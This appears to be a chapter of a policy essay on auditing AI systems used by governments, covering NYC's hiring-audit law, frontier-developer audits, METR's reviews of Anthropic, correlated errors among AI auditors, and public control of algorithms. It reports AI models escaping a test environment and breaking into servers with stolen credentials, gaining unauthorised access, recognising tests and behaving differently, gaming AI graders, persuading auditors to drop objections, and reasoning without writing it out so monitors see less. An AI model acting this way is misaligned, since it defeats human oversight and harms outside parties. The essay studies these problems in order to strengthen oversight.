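New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of AI. It covers software that screens job applicants or employees up for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

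The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool passes 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool does badly must publish the result but can keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks another law.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, some may not have used such software, and some may have used it in ways the law doesn't cover. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses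 it to overrule human judgement. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can stay outside the law by making sure human managers play the predominant role.

An employer whose tool produces an embarrassing ratio can therefore call the tool one factor among several and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that uses no software. Like the British safeguards that stop applying once a human has been meaningfully involved, the rule lets the organisation make the first judgement about whether it is covered.

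Enforcement was weak too. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department relied on complaints instead of looking for violations, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. It also hadn't consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. DLA Piper reports that the department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations and that employers face fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

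The comptroller could be blunt because New Yorkers elect him separately from the mayor, and the department has no say over his job. Without him, the public record would have shown one problem in 32 audits, and the law would have appeared to be working.

A government that required its agencies to audit their AI could avoid the loophole by basing the duty on the type of decision involved. For example, it could require an audit of any software an agency uses on benefit claims, however much weight officials say they give it. That would include some trivial tools, but auditors could deal with those quickly.

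### A plan for auditing the developers

An audit of a ministry can show how the ministry uses a model but not how the developer trained it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because some details have to stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret. Auditors would get secure access to these details, check the company's claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

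Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. At the second, which they want soon for the leading developers, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

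They also want audit findings to expire. A model, the software around it and its users can all change within weeks, so a ministry that relies on last year's audit may have an assessment of a different system.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose financial relationships and would standardise their terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. They would also make people wait before moving between jobs in the industry and jobs in auditing. On who pays, they say only that alternatives to payment by the audited company "should also be urgently explored". The Gujarat results suggest that this should be a high priority. One option is an industry-wide levy, with the supervisory body choosing the auditor.

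That supervisor would be an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit organisation modelled on the accounting board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The hope is that it could keep up with the technology better than a government department while still having legal authority. It would face pressure from the industry, which would supply most of its experts, and from the government, which would have final approval of its standards.

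The proposal has more than 40 co-authors, who don't all endorse every part of it. They include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work from a large audit market. That potential gain is a reason for somebody else to decide how much auditing is enough, though not a reason to reject the proposal.

A more modest step is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that test AI systems. It sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. If most evaluators refuse to work on worse terms, a developer will find it harder to bargain one down by threatening to hire another. But the standard is voluntary, so a newcomer can still accept worse terms to win the work.

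*Frontier AI Auditing* also covers only part of what a government needs. It concentrates on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The supplier's default in the transport ministry example doesn't fit well into any of these categories, because the model ranked the safety rules as its designers intended. A government would therefore need a second audit to check its own settings and who chose them. It could require both audits when it buys a model, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for the audits they propose.

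### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Audits of AI developers are already happening on a small scale, and the non-profit METR has carried out several of the most prominent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since examined Anthropic in more depth, under terms that changed during the year.

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) broadly agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out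 misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

By then Anthropic had agreed to give METR far more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and workspace. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese news report. METR published its first high-access assessment on 5 November.

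| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
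| METR's view of the risk | Low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR learned more under the new terms, but readers could check less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be right, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic decided what to remove, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a redaction keeps information from competitors or spares the company embarrassment. The most useful term in the agreement was METR's right to say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, because readers then know which ones they are taking on trust.

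SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a meaningful check under any such agreement, because it has too few staff, isn't independent, and has only the authority Anthropic gives it, which Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these might have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, but those supervisors get their powers from law, and a bank can't remove them.

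Gyges is right about authority. METR is funded by donations, so its access, which Anthropic controls, is a bigger weakness than its funding. But METR has repeatedly published findings critical of Anthropic. In an earlier review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's February report, METR wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) questioned whether the company had already passed one of its own warning thresholds. This is reasonable evidence that METR is honest, but weak evidence of what would happen if it found something that threatened a major release.

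Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test because training taught it to game the test. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

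Brundage and colleagues disagree. They think that secrecy is often legitimate and want readers to trust a well-regulated auditor. Cotra seems right that auditors don't yet have a standard to apply for catastrophic risk, but much of what a ministry needs to know is simpler. An auditor can check how often a model summarises an asylum interview wrongly and publish the result without revealing how the developer trained the model.

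### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

By 2 October, the press was reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's statement that an investigation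 had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

The three researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In their letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni was working on commitments across several companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three fear that what OpenAI has said about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

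Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a real confidentiality rule while giving an auditor something important, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly when the disclosure is unwelcome. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

Whoever is right, an audit agreement could close the gap this case exposes. It could name the employees who may speak to the auditor, list what they may share, and send disputes to someone outside the company before anyone loses a job. An engineer who isn't sure whether company policy allows an honest answer will probably say little. A government caseworker may likewise know that her team never opens the transcripts but worry about telling an auditor.

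### Whether a state can audit models it depends on

Unlike METR, a public auditor can have a legal right of access that the company can't withdraw. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

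These powers apply to the companies that supply the models. Checking how a ministry has set up a benefits system is mainly a job for national authorities, and the EU's detailed rules for such high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Until then, the Commission could find that a model meets every requirement while nobody examines the cut-off that a benefits office applies to the model's output.

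The United States relies more on informal arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) suggests the result is closer to licensing than the word "voluntary" implies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

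Some secrecy makes sense. If officials published their exact test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and a detailed account of a dangerous ability might help someone misuse it. But the government could say who runs the tests, what standards they apply and what happens to a model that fails without revealing either. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell a careful safety test from a lenient one, or rule out that officials are using the tests to win political favours from a company that needs approval.

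A government that relies on a model may also prefer not to look hard for faults, because a ministry that finds a serious one in its main system may have to suspend it and explain the delays.

Some governments could act on a critical audit much more easily than others. The British asylum summaries save about 23 minutes a case, if the pilot results still hold. At Illingworth's estimate of 17,515 cases a month, switching them off would add roughly 6,700 hours of work a month, which is about 45 full-time caseworkers. The Home Office could absorb that, so it could act on a critical audit if it wanted to. A government that had put half its services on one supplier's agents and let go of the staff who used to do the work would be in a much weaker position, because the supplier would know that the government couldn't act on even an excellent audit.

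The ministry that runs a system is badly placed to audit it, but another part of the state may be able to. New York's comptroller could embarrass a city department because he didn't answer to the city. Many countries have a national audit office that reports to parliament, has its own budget and isn't responsible for running the benefits system. Such an office could choose the auditors, pay them and publish their findings, which covers most of what the Gujarat experiment changed.

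These offices' main shortage is of staff who understand AI models, and they can't match the salaries that developers pay. An office with three such specialists and two million logged decisions to examine would probably use AI for much of the work, and the best model available might come from the company whose system it was auditing.

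## AI systems that audit other AI systems

Three specialists would need about 33 years to review two million decisions at five minutes each. An AI auditor could read them all in days. It could also read material that a national audit office may have nobody qualified to judge, such as the code behind a fraud model.

AI companies already use AI systems to audit other AI systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search for more cases in about 481 million transcripts, most of them from the models' tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full time would need about 90 years to spend a minute on each. The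 review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had gone less well. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones and missed a whole set, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap only when it was collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization.

Reading every claim helps most with faults that affect small groups, such as the fraud model's wrong accusations against 12 per cent of recently widowed claimants. About 20,000 of two million claims would come from such people, and an auditor that read them all could hardly miss 2,400 doubtful accusations.

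AI audits could also make government easier for outsiders to examine. US agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", and no court could closely review every decision these systems affect. Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which judges would check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The agency would also keep a dossier on each system and go through a new legal process for any update that in effect changed the rule the system applies.

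If courts defer to audits, the quality of those audits would matter much more. If AI systems also carry them out, one bad auditor could protect thousands of bad decisions from being overturned.

### Who checks the auditor

If an office uses a second AI to check the first, somebody has to check the second, and a third would need checking too. The last check has to rest on something other than another auditor's opinion. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, engineers made that check by visiting the factories and measuring the smoke again.

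How much each extra check adds depends on whether the auditors miss the same things. This is a bigger difficulty than cost, because a second auditor could recheck one in a hundred of the two million decisions, and a person could recheck one in a hundred of those, which is only 200.

Suppose that two auditors each miss a share *m* of all faults. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both auditors always miss the same faults. When the first auditor has missed a fault, the chance that the second misses it too is *m* + *r*(1 − *m*). Multiplying by *m* gives the share of faults that both miss:

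*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If each misses 10 per cent, one auditor alone would miss 100 faults in every 1,000.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 78 |
| 1 | 100 |

If two AI auditors each miss 10 per cent of faults, the second would catch nine-tenths of the faults the first misses if their misses were independent, but less than half if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. The problem remains even with more accurate auditors. If each misses only 1 per cent of faults, both would miss the same fault in one case out of 10,000 if their misses were independent, but in about 50 if the correlation were 0.5.

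Correlated auditors can also make an office far too confident that few faults remain. In the example with a 10 per cent miss rate and a correlation of 0.5, each auditor finds 900 of the 1,000 faults. Both find 855 of the same faults, so together they find 945. A statistician who assumed that the auditors were independent would estimate the total from the overlap, as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. The estimate would be 900 × 900 / 855, or about 947, so the office would conclude that two faults remained undetected when there were 55.

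### How alike their mistakes are

Agreement alone doesn't measure *r*, because two good models agree most of the time by both being right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will match on 82 per cent by chance. Error consistency is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points on which they also match. Two models that match on 91 per cent of questions gain 9 of those 18 points and score 0.5. When the models are equally accurate, this score equals *r*.

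*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and found that leading models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more errors. In one comparison, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A ministry that bought both could mistakenly treat them as independent auditors.

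The highest figure comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, the model behind the British asylum tools, with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But the models' figure probably overstates how much they share blind spots. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical, even though neither overlooked anything.

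Using models from different developers helps a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested how 15 open models from five families judged the same true and false claims, using a probe, a tool that reads a model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each auditor missed 10 per cent of faults, that would reduce the number both miss from about 42 to 33 per 1,000. Pairing didn't remove the blind spot where both models accept a false claim and reject the true one, and these shared errors produce no disagreement to prompt a second check.

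The overlap may be greater in a real audit. These models judged claims that neither had written, whereas an auditor often judges another model's work. If a model has misread the rule on birthday money, the model auditing its decision may well accept the misreading.

### Talking the auditor round

An auditor that notices a fault may still let it through once the system it is auditing explains itself. Krishnan tested this in May 2026 and reported the results in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* The experiment used 150 made-up cases about procurement, exceptions to access rules, and what a developer must disclose about a new model. In every case, an AI "actor" had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. Each case went through up to four stages:

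1. The actor wrote up its decision and the evidence for it.
2. An AI auditor reached a private verdict.
3. In most cases, the actor then replied to the auditor.
4. The auditor gave a final verdict, and a scorer checked whether the actor had supplied any new evidence.

In the 25 cases where the actor couldn't reply, the auditor never passed a decision that it should have failed. Where the actor could reply, the auditor dropped a justified objection without any new evidence in 12 per cent of cases. In one of these, a model had passed its overall test but done badly on support for small businesses. The auditor spotted the problem, but approved the launch after the actor admitted it and suggested disclosing it and testing further later. Krishnan calls this "caveat laundering", because the actor turns a missing requirement into a careful-sounding note, which the auditor then treats as permission.

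Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence cut the figure to 4 per cent. The remaining failures all concerned disclosure, where the rules leave the most room for interpretation. They were most common when the actor could see the auditor's full reasoning and so could address the exact point in doubt.

The experiment is small. If the auditor's true failure rate without a reply were also 12 per cent, it would still have about a 4 per cent chance of no failures in 25 cases. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Every decision in the experiment also deserved to fail the audit, so an auditor that ignored all replies would have had a perfect score. Real agencies are sometimes right when they object to an audit, and Krishnan didn't measure how often a reply stops an auditor from failing a good decision.

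Krishnan suggests that when an auditor objects that a requirement isn't met, it should pass the decision only after the actor supplies evidence that meets the requirement, or after the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. Krishnan admits this is strict, since a better reading of the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. A milder option is to publish the auditor's first and last verdicts together, so that readers can see which objections disappeared and judge the reasons.

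### Work without an answer key

Auditors also have to make judgements that nobody can look up, such as whether a ministry's plan for testing its model is any good. AI is much less reliable at these. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. That is about 55 pairs, and random guessing would get 46 on average, so even the best model may not have had much skill. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports that newer models did no better than guessing on the same test.

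The same Astra model leads a different test, *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on judgement about experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, doubts that result, partly because the test may be more about designing experiments and partly because the model may have seen some of the answers. If both results are right, an office can't assume that a model with good judgement in one area will have it in another. The office would have to test an auditing model on the kind of work that model will audit.

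AI auditors also tend to favour work like their own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard for employees, yet they preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standard. Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to thousands of hard questions without the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version scored against the correct answers, the small Qwen model had got 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

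A biased AI auditor could distort the work of a whole department. Suppose some caseworkers write their own decisions and others start from an AI draft. If the auditor gives the AI-drafted decisions better marks, managers will encourage everyone to use the drafts, whether or not they are more accurate. Suppliers can also tune a model to score well with the auditor. Mowshowitz finds Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

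### Models that suspect a test

An auditor who tests a model assumes that it behaves the same way in the test as in use, which becomes doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

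Suppose, as a worst case, that a model makes a serious error in 5 per cent of its ordinary work but none when it identifies a run as a test. If it identifies 96 per cent of test runs, 1,000 of them will produce about two serious errors instead of 50, and the auditor will underestimate the model's serious error rate by a factor of 25.

Less is known about how often models act on the possibility that they are being tested than about how often they consider it. In Anthropic's own audits, investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found strong signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a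 result, or by how much.

An AI model can behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an AISI security test in which an earlier model tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because it may not carry over to ordinary work.

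A ministry can avoid part of the problem by auditing decisions its model has already made, since the model wasn't being tested when it made them. It can also have another AI monitor the model's actions and written reasoning as it works. The monitor can stop the model before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as typical for AI agents.

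AI systems are also becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, a forecast by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 expert interviews, warned that the conditions AI oversight depends on could weaken. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

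Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves an AI monitor less to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The company already uses some in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI still finds monitoring useful, though its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand how well many of the techniques work. A ministry could reasonably add a monitor to its other checks, but not replace them with one.

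### Ways to end the chain

An office can find out how good its AI auditors are in several ways that don't depend on yet another model's opinion.

**Planted faults** suit AI auditors even better than human reviewers, because an AI can work through 1,000 of them without getting tired. If it catches 900, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 88 and 92 per cent. Before paying for a second auditor, the office can test it on the same 1,000 faults and measure *r*. If each auditor misses 100 faults and both miss the same 55, *r* is 0.5. As with tests of human reviewers, nobody can plant a kind of fault they haven't thought of. Asking an AI to write the faults may not help, because it could leave out the kinds that similar models overlook.

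**Rival auditors** are useful when the organisations running them want different results. A legal aid charity that runs its own model over a refused claim has a reason to keep looking after the ministry's auditor has stopped. AI safety researchers have proposed a version called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides. But rivals that use similar models can miss the same errors, and a more persuasive debater may win with the weaker case, as Krishnan's actors sometimes did. Rivals also need files that the ministry can't withhold and the freedom to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues lacked that freedom because Anthropic could veto their review.

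In **random human re-examination**, people recheck a random sample of the decisions the AI auditor passed, without seeing its verdict. If they recheck 300 and find nothing wrong, the true fault rate among passed decisions is probably below 1 per cent. With 1.9 million passed decisions, that could still leave up to 19,000 bad ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 rechecks with no faults found, or nearly a year's work for one person at half an hour each. That is a small amount of work for a national system. The method only works if people can tell whether a decision is right, as they can when they compare an interview summary with its transcript. On the research proposals in *TASTE*, the human recheckers would have disagreed with the experts' labels about a quarter of the time.

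**Observable outcomes** don't depend on anyone's opinion. If a fraud model flags somebody for having an undeclared job, payroll records may eventually show whether they have one. But outcomes are slow to appear, and an office usually sees only some of them. It finds out whether the people it investigated committed fraud, but not whether those it cleared did, unless it also investigates a random sample regardless of score. An asylum claimant who was wrongly refused may be unable to tell the Home Office what happened to her after it sent her home.

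AI audits add least at the level where expert models would have the most influence. For interview summaries, planted omissions and human rechecks should work well, because a summary can be checked against its transcript. Audits of fraud scores could rely more on random investigations. A recommendation to a cabinet is much harder to audit, because its effects may take twenty years to appear, the experts disagree, and nobody knows what a planted fault would look like. Rival critics are probably the best check available for such recommendations.

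None of these methods would flag the analyst's figure of £200 for a false accusation unless somebody had already decided to count that figure as a fault.

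## Public control over goals and the power to withdraw a system

An auditor can treat the £200 as a fault only after somebody with authority has decided how much a false accusation should count. In a democracy, that somebody should answer to voters. Meaningful human agency is people's real ability to set a system's goals, understand and reverse its decisions, and withdraw it. Three questions test whether they have it:

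- Can the public set the goals?
- Can officials still do the work without the model?
- Can the government switch the system off at a bearable cost?

A government can keep the legal power to withdraw a system and still be unable to do without it. Parliament may be free to cancel a benefits office's fraud model, but if nobody at the office can assess a claim by hand, cancelling it could hold up payments for months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem in finance, medicine and logistics, where an organisation may have the authority and physical access to stop a system but no workable alternative.

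### Deciding whether to use a model at all

Governments often ask how to use AI without ever asking whether they should. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes this criticism of US states. By 2024, 59 per cent of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available.

Green, who found little evidence to support the rules on human oversight, proposes a two-stage process for deciding whether an agency should adopt a system. The agency first writes a report that justifies the system with evidence, and then the public or an elected body has to approve it.

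The report starts with red lines, which are uses that may be wrong however accurate the system is. Several US jurisdictions have banned or suspended police use of facial recognition and predictive policing for this reason. If a use crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
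|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides most or all of it | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. Taken literally, this standard would exclude most leading commercial models, because their developers keep their training data secret. A ministry that wanted to use one would have to accept less transparency and make up for it with more testing.

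If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they work together. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with ordinary people, then experiments with the officials who would use it, and continued monitoring after launch. None of the rules he surveyed in 2022 required such tests in advance.

Green bases the approval stage for local governments on an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants surveillance technology has to publish a report on the technology's uses and effects. The city council then discusses it at an open meeting and can say no. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how it responded to them. This gives the public much less control than a council vote, because the agency still makes the final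 decision, and agencies now use AI to sort the comments.

The agency also writes the case for its own system, so it has an incentive to seek favourable results, as did the Gujarat factories that hired their own auditors. Someone else should run the tests. Approval could also go out of date quickly, since an analyst might change the £200 figure a month after the vote. To prevent this, the council could approve the important settings along with the system and require a new vote to change them.

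The allocation of donated kidneys in the United States is an encouraging example of public influence over an algorithm's goals. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how complaints about the old formula led to public consultations with patients, doctors and advocates. The process took 20 years, but both doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors.

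### Mandates and registers

A legislature could treat an expert model much as it treats a central bank. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter to the chancellor.

Parliament could similarly require the benefits office to accuse no more than one honest person for each fraud it catches. Of the two cut-offs in the earlier example, only the cautious one meets that limit. The office could choose any model and cut-off within the limit, and its head would have to explain any breach in public. Elected politicians would then set the goal, and the experts would decide only how to meet it.

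The evidence for such mandates comes from central banks. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth. This is only a correlation, and countries that dislike inflation may be more willing to make their central banks independent.

Inflation is also easier to measure than wrongful accusation, and a central bank doesn't usually calculate the inflation figure itself. A benefits office that counted its own false accusations could meet a target for them by undercounting. It could also meet the target by leaving suspicious claims unpaid for months without accusing anyone. An outside body would have to do the counting, and parliament would have to watch for harms that the target omits.

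A public register of algorithms requires much less of a government. It lists the systems that agencies use and what for, so that journalists, lawyers and MPs know what to ask about, but it leaves all the power with the agency. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but in November that year the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since the change. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) still found that people often don't know when AI is affecting them.

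Agencies can easily weaken a register because they write the entries and decide which tools count. For example, an entry describing the fraud model as a tool that "supports officers in prioritising claims" would be accurate but useless. A useful entry would give the model's cut-off, the weight given to avoiding false accusations and the name of the official who approved both. Parliament could give agencies a reason to list their systems by letting people overturn any decision that relied on an unlisted one.

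### Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators

In a citizens' assembly, a representative group of people, chosen largely by lottery, hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Assemblies suit questions that need judgement more than technical knowledge, such as how many false accusations to accept.

The body that commissions a citizens' assembly usually keeps the power to ignore its proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then immediately rejected three of the 149 and let ministers and parliament weaken others. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, the EU panel can also only make recommendations. The commissioning body can also steer an assembly by choosing its question and its experts.

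Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would make the assembly harder to influence, but its recommendations would also be easier to ignore. For a ministry's model, a law might be more practical if it required the minister either to adopt the assembly's recommendation or to ask parliament to vote against it.

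Assemblies have also traditionally been small, with tens or hundreds of members, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI could summarise contributions from tens of thousands of people. California has tried something on this scale with an online programme that opened to every resident in May 2026 (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). Participants most strongly supported making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on safe use. They chose whether to take part, so their priorities may not be those of Californians in general. The goals are also so broad that few politicians would object to them.

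The best-known experiment in AI-mediated deliberation is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Most of the people behind it work at Google DeepMind. It helps a small group to find a statement they can all support:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts a range of possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best few.
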